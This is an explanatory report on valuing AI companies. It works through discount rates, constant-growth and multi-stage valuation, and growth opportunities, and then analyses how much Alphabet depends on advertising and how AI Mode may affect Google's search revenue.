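# How Investors Value AI Companies: Expected Growth, Current Profits and the Case of Alphabet

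## What does a share price say about a company's future?

Investors value a company by estimating the cash it will produce for its owners over its life and working out what that cash is worth today. For companies involved in artificial intelligence (AI), much of the cash is years away, so their share prices depend heavily on how fast investors expect profits to grow. Alphabet, Google's parent company and the main example in this report, has a large, profitable advertising business and spends very heavily on AI. The methods for judging such a share price were developed long before AI and require only school algebra.

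### Price, profit and cash

A share is part of the ownership of a company. Multiplying the share price by the number of shares gives the market capitalisation, the market value of the company's equity. If an invented company has one million shares that trade at $100 each, its market capitalisation is $100 million. Profit, or earnings, is what remains of a year's revenue after costs, interest and tax. If the company makes $4 million, or $4 per share, its price-earnings ratio (P/E) is 25, meaning that a buyer pays $25 for each dollar of yearly profit.

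Profit and cash can differ widely, especially at a company that spends heavily on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. This spending is called capital expenditure. Accountants spread its cost over the asset's assumed life by deducting a yearly charge, called depreciation, from profit. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, so it falls by the whole cost in the year of purchase. A company that pays $5 million for servers with an assumed life of five years lowers this year's free cash flow by $5 million but this year's profit by only $1 million.

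Cash that arrives later is worth less than cash in hand, because cash in hand can be invested now and later cash may never arrive. The discount rate is the yearly return investors require for waiting and bearing that risk. At 9%, $100 due in one year is worth $91.74 today ($100 divided by 1.09), $100 due in ten years is worth about $42, and $100 due in thirty years is worth less than $8.

*The Math of Value and Growth* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2020), a Morgan Stanley paper, describes the discount rate as the return an investor could reasonably expect to earn on an asset of similar risk. Analysts usually estimate it by starting with the yield on ten-year US government bonds and adding an equity risk premium, the extra yearly return investors expect from shares over government bonds. The yield is published, but the premium has to be estimated, and analysts disagree about it. The examples here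 use a rate of 9%, based on a yield of 5% and a premium of 4 percentage points.

### The constant-growth formula

Suppose a company will hand its owners an amount of cash C next year, and that the amount will then grow at a steady rate g for ever. With a discount rate r, the value today is the sum

V = C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + C(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term is the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). Multiply the whole series by that ratio, subtract the result from the original, and everything cancels except the opening term:

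V × [1 − (1 + g)/(1 + r)] = C/(1 + r)

The bracket equals (r − g)/(1 + r), which leaves

**V = C / (r − g)**

The formula holds only when g is smaller than r; otherwise the terms never shrink and the sum has no limit. It is often named after the economist Myron Gordon. An early source is Gordon and Shapiro's *Capital Equipment Analysis*, in which they tried to find the rate of profit a firm should require from new equipment. In a simple example from Mauboussin and Callahan's *Competitive Advantage Period* (2026), $2 of distributable cash, a 7% cost of capital and 3% growth give a value of $50.

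The formula divides by the difference between two similar numbers, so a small change in either one changes the value a lot. The table shows the value of a share that will pay $5 next year.

| Growth for ever | r = 8% | r = 9% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $100 | $83 | $71 |
| 4% | $125 | $100 | $83 |
| 5% | $167 | $125 | $100 |
| 6% | $250 | $167 | $125 |

At a 9% discount rate, raising expected growth from 4% to 5% increases the share's value by a quarter, even though next year's cash is still $5. Two careful analysts who differ by one percentage point on both growth and the discount rate can value the same share at $100 (4% growth, 9% discount rate) and $167 (5% growth, 8% discount rate).

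The ten-year yield, which is part of the discount rate, rose a good deal in 2026. Aswath Damodaran, a professor of finance at New York University, put it at 4.18% at the start of the year and 4.75% at the end of August (*Interest Rates and Stock Prices*, 2026), then at 5.29% by the end of September (*Stock Prices, Earnings and Cashflows*, 2026). If the risk premium stays the same, September's rise of 0.54 points cuts the value of the $5 share by about 6% when investors expect no growth, by 10% when they expect 4% growth and by 15% when they expect 6%. The loss is larger when expected growth is higher because more of the share's value comes from cash further in the future.

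Yet share prices held up in September. Damodaran attributes this to companies reporting higher profits than investors had expected and to rising forecasts for 2027 and 2028, which made the top of the fraction grow along with the bottom. Carlson (2026) reports in *Earnings & Expectations* that by the end of October the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, was up around 12% for the year, while earnings had grown almost 30%. On those figures, the index's P/E fell by roughly 14%.

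In November, by contrast, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10% in a week, and the chip maker Nvidia lost 23% even though its quarterly revenue had more than doubled to $115.8 billion. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, attributes part of Nvidia's fall to a scandal around its chief executive, and the wider drop to high valuations combined with bond yields near 5%. One week of prices cannot separate those causes, but it shows that excellent current results don't protect a share price when investors lower their expectations of later results or require a higher return.

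No company can outgrow the economy forever, so analysts rarely apply the formula directly to a fast-growing company. They forecast cash year by year for perhaps ten or fifteen years, then use the formula, or something like it, for everything after that. The value of those later years, called the terminal value, can far exceed the rest. Mauboussin and Callahan recount that the investor Benjamin Graham, reviewing John Burr Williams's 1938 book on discounting dividends, noticed that the terminal value made up 95% of the total in one case study.

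A multi-stage model is just as sensitive to expected growth as the simple formula. In a 2020 paper, Mauboussin and Callahan model a company whose profit grows 10% a year for 15 years, with a 6.7% discount rate and a 20% return on new investment. The model gives it a P/E of 32.3. Cutting growth to 7% lowers next year's profit by less than 3%, from $110 to $107, but the P/E falls to 24.9. A drop of about a quarter in the share price may therefore be a reasonable response to a slightly weaker forecast of next year's profit, provided the forecast changes the outlook for all 15 years.

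### Splitting the price in two

The economists Miller and Modigliani (1961), in *Dividend Policy, Growth, and the Valuation of Shares*, showed that a company's value has two parts. One is what its current profit would be worth if it continued unchanged for ever. This is the constant-growth formula with g set to zero, or E/r, where E is yearly profit. A company that only replaces what wears out can pay its whole profit to its owners, which is why profit can stand in for cash here. The other part is the value of growth opportunities, the part of the price that current profits, held constant for ever, cannot explain:

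**Price = E/r + value of growth opportunities**

The invented company has a share price of $100, a profit of $4 per share and a discount rate of 9%. If its profit never grew, a share would be worth 4/0.09, or about $44, so expected growth has to account for the other $56. Without growth, its P/E would be 1/0.09, or about 11, instead of 25.

The $56 is a remainder, so any error in the other numbers changes it. Growth accounts for 50% of the price at a discount rate of 8%, and 60% at a rate of 10%. Unusually high profit in the year used makes the growth part look too small, and unusually low profit makes it look too large. If investors are overpaying, the excess is also counted as growth.

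For comparison, Mauboussin and Callahan calculate that the no-growth part averaged two-thirds of the price of the S&P 500 between 1961 and 2025. At the start of 2026 it was close to half. They add that when growth has made up a large share of the price, returns over the next ten years have tended to be below average.

That is a tendency across the whole market, but individual companies can justify a very large growth component. *Market-Expected Return on Investment* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2021) values Microsoft as of July 2003 using the profits and investments it later reported up to 2020. Holding the opening year's profit constant accounts for only $61 billion of the $248.7 billion business value, and growth accounts for the other three-quarters. Adding Microsoft's cash gives $28.56 a share. The market price at the time was $26.15, so the growth that followed justified what buyers paid.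 But Microsoft was one of the great successes of those years, and the same calculation for a company that had stalled would show buyers paying for growth that never came. A later section calculates how much growth Alphabet's price requires.

### When growth is worth nothing

Growth costs money, and whether it adds value depends on what that money earns. Suppose the invented company spends one year's profit of $4 million on new equipment instead of paying it to its owners.

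| Yearly return on the new equipment | Extra yearly profit | Growth in profit | Value of the extra profit at 9% | Gain or loss to owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | $0.18m | 4.5% | $2m | −$2m |
| 9% | $0.36m | 9% | $4m | 0 |
| 18% | $0.72m | 18% | $8m | +$4m |

In the middle row, profit rises by 9%, but the owners are no richer than if they had taken the cash. Profit also grows in the top row, where the owners lose half their money.

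The constant-growth formula implies that growth adds value only when new investment earns more than the discount rate. To grow its profit at a rate g, a company that earns a return R on new investment must reinvest a fraction g/R of its profit. Owners receive the rest, so the company is worth E(1 − g/R)/(r − g), where E is profit and r is the discount rate. If R equals r, the value is E/r, whatever the growth rate. Miller and Modigliani wrote that the essence of growth "is not expansion, but the existence of opportunities to invest" at better than normal returns.

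Under this rule, the growth needed to justify the $100 price also depends on the return the company earns on new investment. If it earns 20%, profit must grow 6.25% a year for ever. If it earns 12%, the required growth is 7.5%, because more of the profit has to go back into the business. If it earns only 9%, no growth rate below the discount rate justifies the price. A forecast of rapid growth is therefore incomplete without a forecast of how much the company must invest to achieve it.

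How long high returns can last also matters, since they attract competitors. Mauboussin and Callahan define the "competitive advantage period" as the number of years in which a company can still find investments that return more than its cost of capital. They expect most share prices to imply a period of 5 to 20 years.

AI makes this condition unusually hard to meet because every answer from a model uses chips and electricity, whereas ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more user. In a June 2026 interview that excessreturnspod published as *Full Transcript*, Damodaran warned that growth with very heavy reinvestment and thin margins can destroy value. He still expected AI to create some value, but far less than the size of the market first suggests.

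### Four kinds of business in one trade

Investors and journalists use "AI company" for businesses that earn money in quite different ways. Damodaran (2026) sorts the field into four groups in *The AI Trade Deconstructed*.

| Group | Examples | Where its money from AI comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Nvidia and other chip makers; electrical equipment, power and property firms | Sales to those who build data centres |
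| Builders | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | Leasing out data-centre capacity, and using it in their own products |
| Product firms | Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Palantir | Subscriptions and charges for use |
| Customers | Businesses and individuals | Lower costs or higher sales of their own, if AI delivers them |

Money flows from the bottom of this table to the top. Customers pay product firms, product firms pay builders for computing capacity, and builders pay suppliers. For now, builders are spending far more than customers pay, and accounting rules make the combined result look better in profits than in cash. Suppose a builder buys $100 billion of chips before any customer has bought anything. The chips have an assumed life of five years, and they cost the supplier $40 billion to make. Before tax, the supplier reports a profit of $60 billion this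 year, and the builder reports $20 billion of depreciation. Their combined profit rises by $40 billion, while their combined cash falls by $40 billion.

Damodaran finds this effect in the real figures, where the construction boom has raised the total profits of US companies and so supported share prices while interest rates climbed. In August, the economist Torsten Slok put it more bluntly: "Profits are currently being funded by investors rather than earned from customers" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn't make sense*).

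This weakens the no-growth calculation most for suppliers. Holding a chip maker's profit constant for ever assumes that builders will always keep buying at today's pace, so it is less cautious than it sounds. For builders, the question is whether the new data centres will earn more than the discount rate. Product firms often have little or no current profit to hold constant, so nearly all their value is growth, and they need different valuation methods.

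All of this ultimately depends on how much customers spend, and estimates vary. Damodaran puts revenue from AI products and services at about $250 billion a year, using run-rate figures that leading firms have leaked, which scale a recent month's or quarter's revenue up to a full year. The analyst Azeem Azhar, in another *Full Transcript* from excessreturnspod, estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. The different methods explain some of the gap, because a run-rate is well above the past year's total when sales are growing quickly.

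Both figures are small compared with what investors are counting on. Damodaran's August slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), assume a market value of roughly $5 trillion for all AI product and service firms and an operating margin of 20%. To justify that value, the firms would together need about $5 trillion in yearly revenue within ten years. Their revenue would have to grow about 35% a year to reach that level from $250 billion.

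Some companies belong to more than one group. SpaceX sells AI models and rents data-centre space to Google and Anthropic, which compete with it in selling models. Alphabet builds data centres, leases capacity to other firms and sells its own Gemini models. It can pay for much of this from its advertising business, which was making large profits long before these activities began.

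## How does Alphabet make its money, and how much depends on advertising?

Advertising brought in 64% of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and most of that came from ads beside Google's search results. The rest came mainly from renting out computing capacity and software, and from subscriptions, apps and phones.

### How a search advertisement earns money

Someone who searches Google for "waterproof hiking boots" may be about to buy a pair. Shoe shops will pay well to advertise in those results, whereas a television advertisement for boots reaches many viewers who don't want any. Most searches don't have this commercial value. Google said in 2020 that about 80% of searches had shown no advertisements at the top of the results.

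When a search does attract advertisers, Google runs an automatic auction among them. Each advertiser bids the most it would pay for a click. Google predicts how likely the user is to click each ad, and ranks the ads roughly by the bid multiplied by that likelihood. Suppose three shops compete for a single ad space on a page that Google shows 1,000 times.

| Shop | Bid per click | Predicted clicks | Bid × clicks |
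|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | 20 | $80 |
| B | $3 | 40 | $120 |
| C | $2 | 30 | $60 |

Shop B wins, although A bid more. B pays only enough to match A, which is $80 divided by 40 clicks, or $2 a click, and Google earns $80. If Google had ranked the shops by bid alone, A would have won and paid about $3 a click to beat B. Google would have earned only about $60 from A's 20 clicks. In the real auction, Google also sets minimum prices and judges the quality of the page each advertisement links to.

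In this example, a good prediction earns Google an extra $20. Gains like this are why Google used machine learning in its business long before chatbots. *Ad Click Prediction* (2013) describes a Google system that learned from past clicks and made billions of predictions a day. Google later added automated bidding, in which the advertiser sets a goal, such as a cost per sale, and software chooses each bid. Since 2019 it has also used language models to help rank ordinary search results. There is therefore no clean "before AI" period with which to compare today's search revenue.

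Google records revenue from this kind of advertisement when a user engages with it, according to Alphabet's second-quarter filing (Alphabet, 2026). It records revenue from brand advertising, which aims to make a name familiar, when the advertisement appears or someone views it. Search revenue is thus roughly the number of paid clicks times the cost per click, the average amount an advertiser pays per click. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks rose 8% and the cost per click rose 4% in the third quarter, which together match the 12% rise in search revenue.

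### Paying for traffic

Google also pays other companies, including browser makers, mobile carriers and phone manufacturers, to send it searches. The best known is Apple, which makes Google the default search engine in its Safari browser. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022, according to evidence in the US government's antitrust case over search. An economist testifying for Google disclosed that Apple received 36% of the revenue from searches made in Safari.

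On those terms, Google keeps $1.28 of a $2 click. If it stopped paying, it would keep the full $2 from each click by users who stayed, so it would earn less only if more than 36% of the Safari revenue went elsewhere. Google kept paying, which suggests it feared losing at least that much, perhaps because a rival could have bought the default position instead.

Another group of partners, the Google Network, consists of websites and apps that carry ads sold by Google. Alphabet generally counts the advertiser's full payment as revenue and the partner's share as a cost. Payments to both groups, called traffic acquisition costs, were $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. That was 20% of advertising revenue, down from 21% two years earlier. Alphabet's annual report for 2025 attributes the decline mainly to a shift in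 revenue from the Network to Google's own search pages.

### Revenue and profit by business

The table gives Alphabet's results for July to September 2026. Most of the figures come from *YouTube ad revenue grows, but slows, during Alphabet's Q3* (Keys, 2026), and those for Other Bets come from *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The "central items" row is the company totals minus the other businesses.

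| Business | Revenue | Share of revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and other | $63.35bn | 49.7% | 12% | not reported |
| YouTube advertising | $11.21bn | 8.8% | 9% | not reported |
| Google Network | $7.46bn | 5.8% | 1% | not reported |
| **All advertising** | **$82.01bn** | **64.3%** | **11%** | **not reported** |
| Subscriptions, platforms and devices | $14.29bn | 11.2% | 11% | not reported |
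| **Google Services** (all the above) | **$96.30bn** | **75.5%** | **11%** | **$39.16bn** |
| **Google Cloud** | **$30.71bn** | **24.1%** | **103%** | **$11.12bn** |
| Other Bets | $0.37bn | 0.3% | 8% | −$2.05bn |
| Central items | $0.19bn | 0.2% | – | −$7.65bn |
| **Alphabet** | **$127.58bn** | **100%** | **25%** | **$40.58bn** |

"Search and other" includes ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store. Subscriptions include YouTube TV and Google One, which offers access to the most capable Gemini models, so a little of Alphabet's consumer AI revenue is in that row. Google Cloud rents out computing capacity, sells office software and has begun selling complete systems built around Google's own AI chips. Other Bets is a group of younger businesses, the best known of which is the robotaxi company Waymo.

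The 64% figure includes money that Google passes on to partners. Subtracting these payments, called traffic acquisition costs, from both advertising and total revenue lowers advertising's share to 59%.

Advertising probably accounts for a larger share of Alphabet's profit than of its revenue, but nobody outside the company can calculate the exact share. Alphabet reports a single profit figure for Google Services, which combines advertising with app sales, subscriptions and phones. It also divides some shared costs between segments. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists the use of technical infrastructure and offices among the costs allocated to both Services and Cloud. The costs it records centrally include research on general AI models that serve several businesses, a problem discussed in a later section.

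Advertising's profit can still be estimated roughly. If subscriptions, platforms and devices earned the same 41% margin as Services overall, advertising's profit was about $33 billion in the quarter. If they only broke even, advertising earned all $39 billion of Services' profit. That is 66% to 78% of the combined profit of Services and Cloud, before subtracting losses at Other Bets and central costs. The true figure could be outside this range, since app-store commissions may be more profitable than advertising and some subscriptions may lose money.

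Cloud's share of profit has grown quickly. Services earned 94% of the two segments' combined profit in the third quarter of 2024 and 90% a year later, based on figures in the third-quarter 2025 results release (Alphabet, 2025). By the third quarter of 2026 its share had fallen to 78%, even though its profit had risen 17% in a year.

### A smaller share of a larger company

Alphabet (2026) reports total revenue of $75 billion for 2015. Its annual reports show how advertising's share of revenue has changed since then.

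| Period | Advertising revenue | Total revenue | Advertising share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $67bn | $75bn | 90% |
| 2018 | $116bn | $137bn | 85% |
| 2021 | $209bn | $258bn | 81% |
| 2024 | $265bn | $350bn | 76% |
| 2025 | $295bn | $403bn | 73% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $82bn | $128bn | 64% |

Advertising's share of revenue fell by 17 percentage points over ten years, then by another nine in three quarters. Advertising revenue did not shrink in either period. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $7.8 billion higher than a year earlier, while Cloud revenue was $15.6 billion higher. If Cloud had grown only as fast as advertising, advertising's share would have stayed at about 72%. Alphabet is becoming less dependent on advertising because it is selling far more computing capacity, much of it for AI, and providing that capacity requires much heavier investment.

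Meta and Amazon, two other large sellers of advertising, depend on it to very different degrees. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, earned about $196 billion of its $201 billion revenue from advertising in 2025, or 98%. Amazon earned about $69 billion of its $717 billion that way, or 10%. Meta's AI spending therefore has to pay off largely through better advertising, while Alphabet and Amazon can also sell AI computing to other businesses.

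Amazon also shows why revenue shares can be a misleading guide to profit. Its cloud business brought in 18% of revenue in 2025 but more than half of operating profit, because retailing has thin margins. Amazon doesn't publish its advertising profit, which could likewise be far more than a tenth of the total.

### What dependence means for a valuation

An investor might welcome Alphabet's dependence on Google Services, which kept 41 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, after paying its partners. That profit has let Alphabet support ventures that lose money for years. Other Bets lost $2.05 billion in the quarter, equal to about 5% of Alphabet's operating profit. Yet investors valued Waymo, one of these ventures, at $126 billion in a February funding round, as Hong reports. Waymo now relies more on outside money, including its first loan, of $5 billion,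 in October. Advertising profit also no longer covers all of Alphabet's investment. Capital expenditure in the quarter exceeded the operating profit of Google Services by about $12.2 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

Advertising also rises and falls with the economy. A shop can lower its bids or stop a campaign within a day, whereas cloud customers often sign contracts lasting several years. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet had a backlog (contracted revenue it had not yet recognised) of $519.5 billion. Google Cloud accounted for 99% of it, based on figures in Alphabet's second-quarter filing, so advertising had almost no contracted revenue to soften a downturn.

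A fall in advertising revenue would reduce Alphabet's profit by a larger percentage than it would reduce total revenue. Suppose advertising revenue had been 10% lower in the third quarter of 2026, a loss of $8.2 billion. Payments to partners would have fallen by about $1.6 billion, but data centres and salaries would have cost nearly the same. Operating profit would have been about $6.6 billion lower, a drop of 16%.

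Such a drop matters less to a long-term valuation if it soon reverses. Google's advertising revenue fell 8% in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic closed many businesses, but rose 43% in 2021. An investor who treated the fall as permanent would have badly undervalued the company.

Regulators can do more lasting damage, though less through fines than through court orders that permanently reduce profit. In July 2026 Alphabet paid $5.2 billion, including interest, for a European fine over its Android phone software. That is about twelve days of operating profit at the third quarter's rate. A court order that lowered profit by 1% for ever would cost about $1.6 billion a year. With a 9% discount rate and no growth, that loss has a present value of about $18 billion before tax.

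Orders of this kind are already in force or under consideration. A US court ruled against Google in the search case in August 2024. It found that Google had charged more for text advertisements than a competitive market would allow. On that view, some of the high margin that attracts investors comes from conduct the government wants to stop. The final judgment, entered in December 2025, restricts how Google distributes its services and requires it to share some search data with competitors. Both sides have appealed.

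A second US case concerns the tools Google provides to websites that sell advertising space. The government has asked for structural remedies, which could include selling part of the business, and Alphabet warns that these could materially harm it. An order that weakened search could do far more harm, because the advertising on other companies' sites and apps that Google reports as Network revenue makes up less than 6% of Alphabet's total revenue, and Google pays part of that to its partners.

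Search also depends on people's habit of going to Google first when they want to find or buy something. If users get used to starting somewhere else, they may not come back the way advertisers do after a recession. Investors would then have to lower their forecasts for every later year, which can cut a company's value sharply even if next year's cash flow is unchanged.

Alphabet lost $482 billion in market value on October 29, 2026, the day after it reported 12% growth in search revenue. Hong reports that analysts attributed the fall to the search business, but also says shareholders were punishing Alphabet for its spending, so worries about search may explain only part of the loss.

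## Is AI adding to search advertising or replacing it?

Google's search advertising is still growing, but searches in one of its main AI products earn less than ordinary ones. Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 19% in the first. To know whether AI helped or hurt search revenue, an investor would need to know what users would have done without it.

Google has put AI answers into Search in two ways. AI Overviews are short answers, written by a Gemini model, that appear above the ordinary results. AI Mode replaces the page of links with a conversation in which the user can ask follow-up questions. AI Mode opened to all US users in May 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Is AI Mode doomed?*), and Google offers no setting that turns either product off. Google has been joining the two, which Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described in July 2026 as "one seamless search experience"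 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

### How AI can raise or lower search revenue

AI can raise revenue by encouraging people to search more and to write longer queries. Extra searches bring in money only if some of them interest advertisers. With longer queries, Google learns much more about what a person would buy. Someone who once typed "hiking boots" might now ask for waterproof boots for wide feet, under $150, for a week in Scotland. Google can then choose a more suitable advertisement and predict clicks more accurately, which raises what it earns from an auction.

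AI answers also create new places for advertisements. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads* (Rijo, 2026) describes a single AI Mode answer that showed shoppers four sponsored placements. Google had announced two weeks earlier that it would extend AI Mode advertising to ten more countries.

The same answers can lower revenue by removing the need to click. A shopper comparing boots might once have clicked on three advertisements to read about three pairs. If the AI answer compares them, the shopper may click once, or not at all. Advertisers may bid more for the remaining click, because the shopper is closer to buying. Revenue falls only if the price per click does not rise enough to make up for the lost clicks.

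Google loses more when a user asks a rival assistant instead, because it cannot show an advertisement. AI answers also use more computing power than a page of links, so a search can bring in the same revenue but less profit.

### New searches and replaced searches

Rising revenue does not show whether AI is adding to search advertising or replacing it. Suppose Google handled 1,000 ordinary searches last year and earned an average of 6 cents from each, for a total of $60. This year it handles 950 ordinary searches and 200 in AI Mode, which earn 3 cents each. Searches are up 15% and revenue is up 5%, to $63. Whether AI Mode raised or lowered revenue depends on how many ordinary searches there would have been without it.

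| Ordinary searches this year without AI Mode | Revenue without AI Mode | Effect of AI Mode on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | $66 | −$3 |
| 1,000 | $60 | +$3 |
| 900, because some users leave for a rival | $54 | +$9 |

In the top row, 150 of the AI Mode searches replaced ordinary ones and 50 were new, while in the middle row 50 were replacements and 150 were new. Because an AI Mode search earns half as much as an ordinary one in this example, Google needs one new search to make up for each one replaced. If it earned only a quarter as much, Google would need three. Higher computing costs would also increase the number of new searches needed. An extra cent per AI answer would add $2 in costs and leave a gain of only $1 in the middle row.

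The bottom row is the best case for Google's strategy. If people want AI answers and will go elsewhere to get them, Google is better off earning 3 cents from a search than losing it. An investor who compares AI Mode only with last year's results page will miss this benefit.

### What clicks and prices show

Alphabet does not report revenue from AI Mode, but its quarterly filings show how paid clicks and cost per click have changed. Rijo gives the 2026 figures.

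| Change on a year earlier | Third quarter of 2025 | First nine months of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid clicks | +7% | +11% | +8% |
| Cost per click | +7% | +4% | +4% |
| Search revenue | +14.5% | about +16% | +12% |

Compared with a year earlier, the slower growth came entirely from prices. Clicks grew slightly faster than before, which does not fit the simple claim that AI answers are wiping out clicks on advertisements. Click growth did weaken during 2026, however. The nine-month figures imply that it was about 12% or 13% in the first half and four or five percentage points lower in the third quarter, while price growth barely changed.

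These measures cover all of "Search and other", including services such as Gmail, and do not separate AI Mode from ordinary results. The cost per click is an average, so it can fall even if no advertiser pays less, for example if clicks on cheap advertisements grow faster than clicks on expensive ones. Exchange rates also affect it.

They also omit the number of searches. Pichai said that searches in the third quarter grew at their fastest yearly rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), but the change in paid clicks per search depends on the exact rate. If searches rose 15%, for instance, an 8% rise in paid clicks would mean about 6% fewer paid clicks per search. The number of searches may also mean something different now, because someone who asks AI Mode three follow-up questions could generate four queries, where they once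 made one search and read a website.

A search can succeed without a click if the results page answers the user's question. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) studies this "good abandonment". The researchers trained a measure of success on complete search sessions that people had reviewed, and 12 randomised experiments gave initial evidence that the measure moves in the right direction. A satisfied user may return the following week with a more commercial question, but the first week's click count would not capture that benefit.

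### Why growth slowed in 2026

Search revenue grew 17% in the last quarter of 2025, Pichai said in *Q4 earnings call*. It grew 19%, 17% and 12% in the first three quarters of 2026. Analysts had expected 15% growth in the third quarter, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, gave investors four reasons for the slowdown between the second and third quarters. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn't Follow*, lists them:

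- Exchange rates, which Schindler called the largest single cause.
- Some retailers in Asia and the Pacific advertised less after the European Union ended a customs exemption for cheap imports.
- Media and entertainment companies returned to normal spending after the football World Cup.
- Searches in AI Mode grew quickly and earned less than traditional searches.

Chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi added a fifth, that growth had already sped up in the third quarter of 2025, which made the comparison harder. Measuring growth over two years is one way to test this.

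| Quarter of 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | Growth in the same quarter of 2025 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19% | 10% | 31% |
| Second | 17% | 12% | 31% |
| Third | 12% | 14.5% | 28% |

If two-year growth had stayed at 31%, revenue would have risen about 14% in the third quarter, so the stronger comparison accounts for roughly half of the five-point slowdown. It does not explain why growth fell short of forecasts, because analysts already knew the 2025 figures when they predicted 15%. The comparison will be even harder in the fourth quarter. Even if two-year growth holds at 28%, yearly growth will drop to 9% or 10%, so another slowdown would not by itself show that AI is doing more damage to search advertising.

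Currency probably explains less. Forrester estimates that exchange rates account for one or two points of the five-point slowdown in Search, because they added about a point to Alphabet's total growth in the second quarter and slightly reduced it in the third. Alphabet doesn't publish a currency-adjusted figure for Search, so he assumes that it is about as exposed as the rest of the company. The click figures also suggest a limited role. Growth slowed in the number of clicks, which a weaker euro doesn't change, since it only lowers the dollar value of each click. But the published figures are rounded, so price growth could have fallen by up to about a point and a half, and an underlying rise in prices could have hidden a larger currency effect.

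The evidence for a weak advertising market is mixed. YouTube's advertising growth slowed from 13% to 9% between the second and third quarters, almost as much as Search, although AI answers do not replace YouTube videos in the same way. This suggests that shared causes, such as currency and the World Cup, slowed both businesses, though the World Cup probably mattered more to YouTube. Amazon's advertising growth fell much further, from 26% to 10.9%, but *Amazon ad growth halves to 11%* (Rijo, 2026) links this to a change in the date of its Prime Day sale. Online shopping was strong. Merchants using Shopify, which provides software for online shops, sold 29% more than a year earlier, according to *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x* (Rijo, 2026).

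Schindler's statement about AI Mode is unusually good evidence, because Google can see what each kind of search earns and has little reason to admit that its new product earns less. But he ranked AI Mode below currency as a cause of the slowdown and gave no figure for it. The harder comparison and currency explain all but perhaps one point of the slowdown, which leaves that point for AI Mode, the retailers and the World Cup together. This estimate is rough, and AI Mode's effect could be larger if other advertising improvements offset part of it.

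Forrester, who runs a company that measures how often brands appear in AI answers, argues that AI Mode matters most for the future because the other causes should fade, while Google is deliberately moving more searches into AI Mode. AI Mode's effect need not last if Google learns to earn more from each search there, and Google has managed a similar change before. In the third quarter of 2012, as people moved from computers to phones, its average cost per click fell 15%, but paid clicks rose 33% and search advertising kept growing. However, Google faced weaker rivals for those users then than it does now.

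### What studies of users have found

A randomised field experiment is the best way to measure the effect of an AI answer, because chance decides who sees it. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses one the *Washington Post* ran on its site's search engine in October and November 2024. Of 37,561 readers, 26,639 saw only ordinary results, while 10,922 saw the results below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. The researchers conclude that AI search spread readers' attention more widely and increased the information they had in common. The two groups differed slightly before they searched, but adjusting for this barely changed the estimates.

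The experiment shows that an AI answer can change what people read without making them stop reading articles. It provides little evidence about Google's revenue, because every result led to the *Post*'s own journalism and readers were not choosing between advertisers.

The evidence on Google itself is mostly observational. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed the browsing of 900 people for a month in 2025, covering 68,879 different searches. About 18% of searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They very rarely clicked on the sources cited in the overview, and they were more likely to end their browsing session after seeing an overview.

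If overviews caused that whole difference, they would have reduced clicks on results across all searches by about 8%, since most pages had no overview. At the same click rates, overviews on half of all searches would reduce clicks by 23%. But Google chooses which searches get an overview, and people asking a simple factual question may click less even without one. The researchers also collected copies of the result pages on April 10 and 11, after the browsing, so some may differ from what people saw.

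*Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) reports on a study that tracked more than 1,000 users and found that AI Mode sent fewer clicks to websites and that people disliked it. None of these studies measures the effect on advertising revenue, which is what investors most need to know.

Google could measure AI Mode's effect by withholding it from a random group of users and comparing what they spend time on and click with what other users do. It often runs tests of this kind. In late October one user reported that the AI Mode button had disappeared from a browser session. The journalist Barry Schwartz publicised the report but could not reproduce it, and Rijo found no explanation from Google. A missing button is weak evidence that Google is retreating from AI Mode when it is expanding advertising there.

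### Publishers' clicks and advertisers' clicks

Most studies count clicks on ordinary results, which earn Google no money. If someone reads an AI Overview about the causes of tides instead of visiting a science website, the website loses a visitor, but Google loses no advertising click. A fall in publishers' traffic is therefore poor evidence of a fall in search revenue.

Publishers seem to be losing traffic. Chartbeat, which measures visits to news sites, found that search's share of North American page views fell from 21% to 12%, according to *Safari 27 blocks identity firms* (Rijo, 2026). Taboola, which places ads and recommended links on publishers' sites, cited AI summaries when its revenue fell 6.9%. Meanwhile, paid clicks on Google's own properties kept rising.

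Google bears part of the publishers' loss through the Google Network, whose ads appeared 14% less often in the third quarter than a year earlier. Ad prices rose 14%, however, and revenue was nearly flat.

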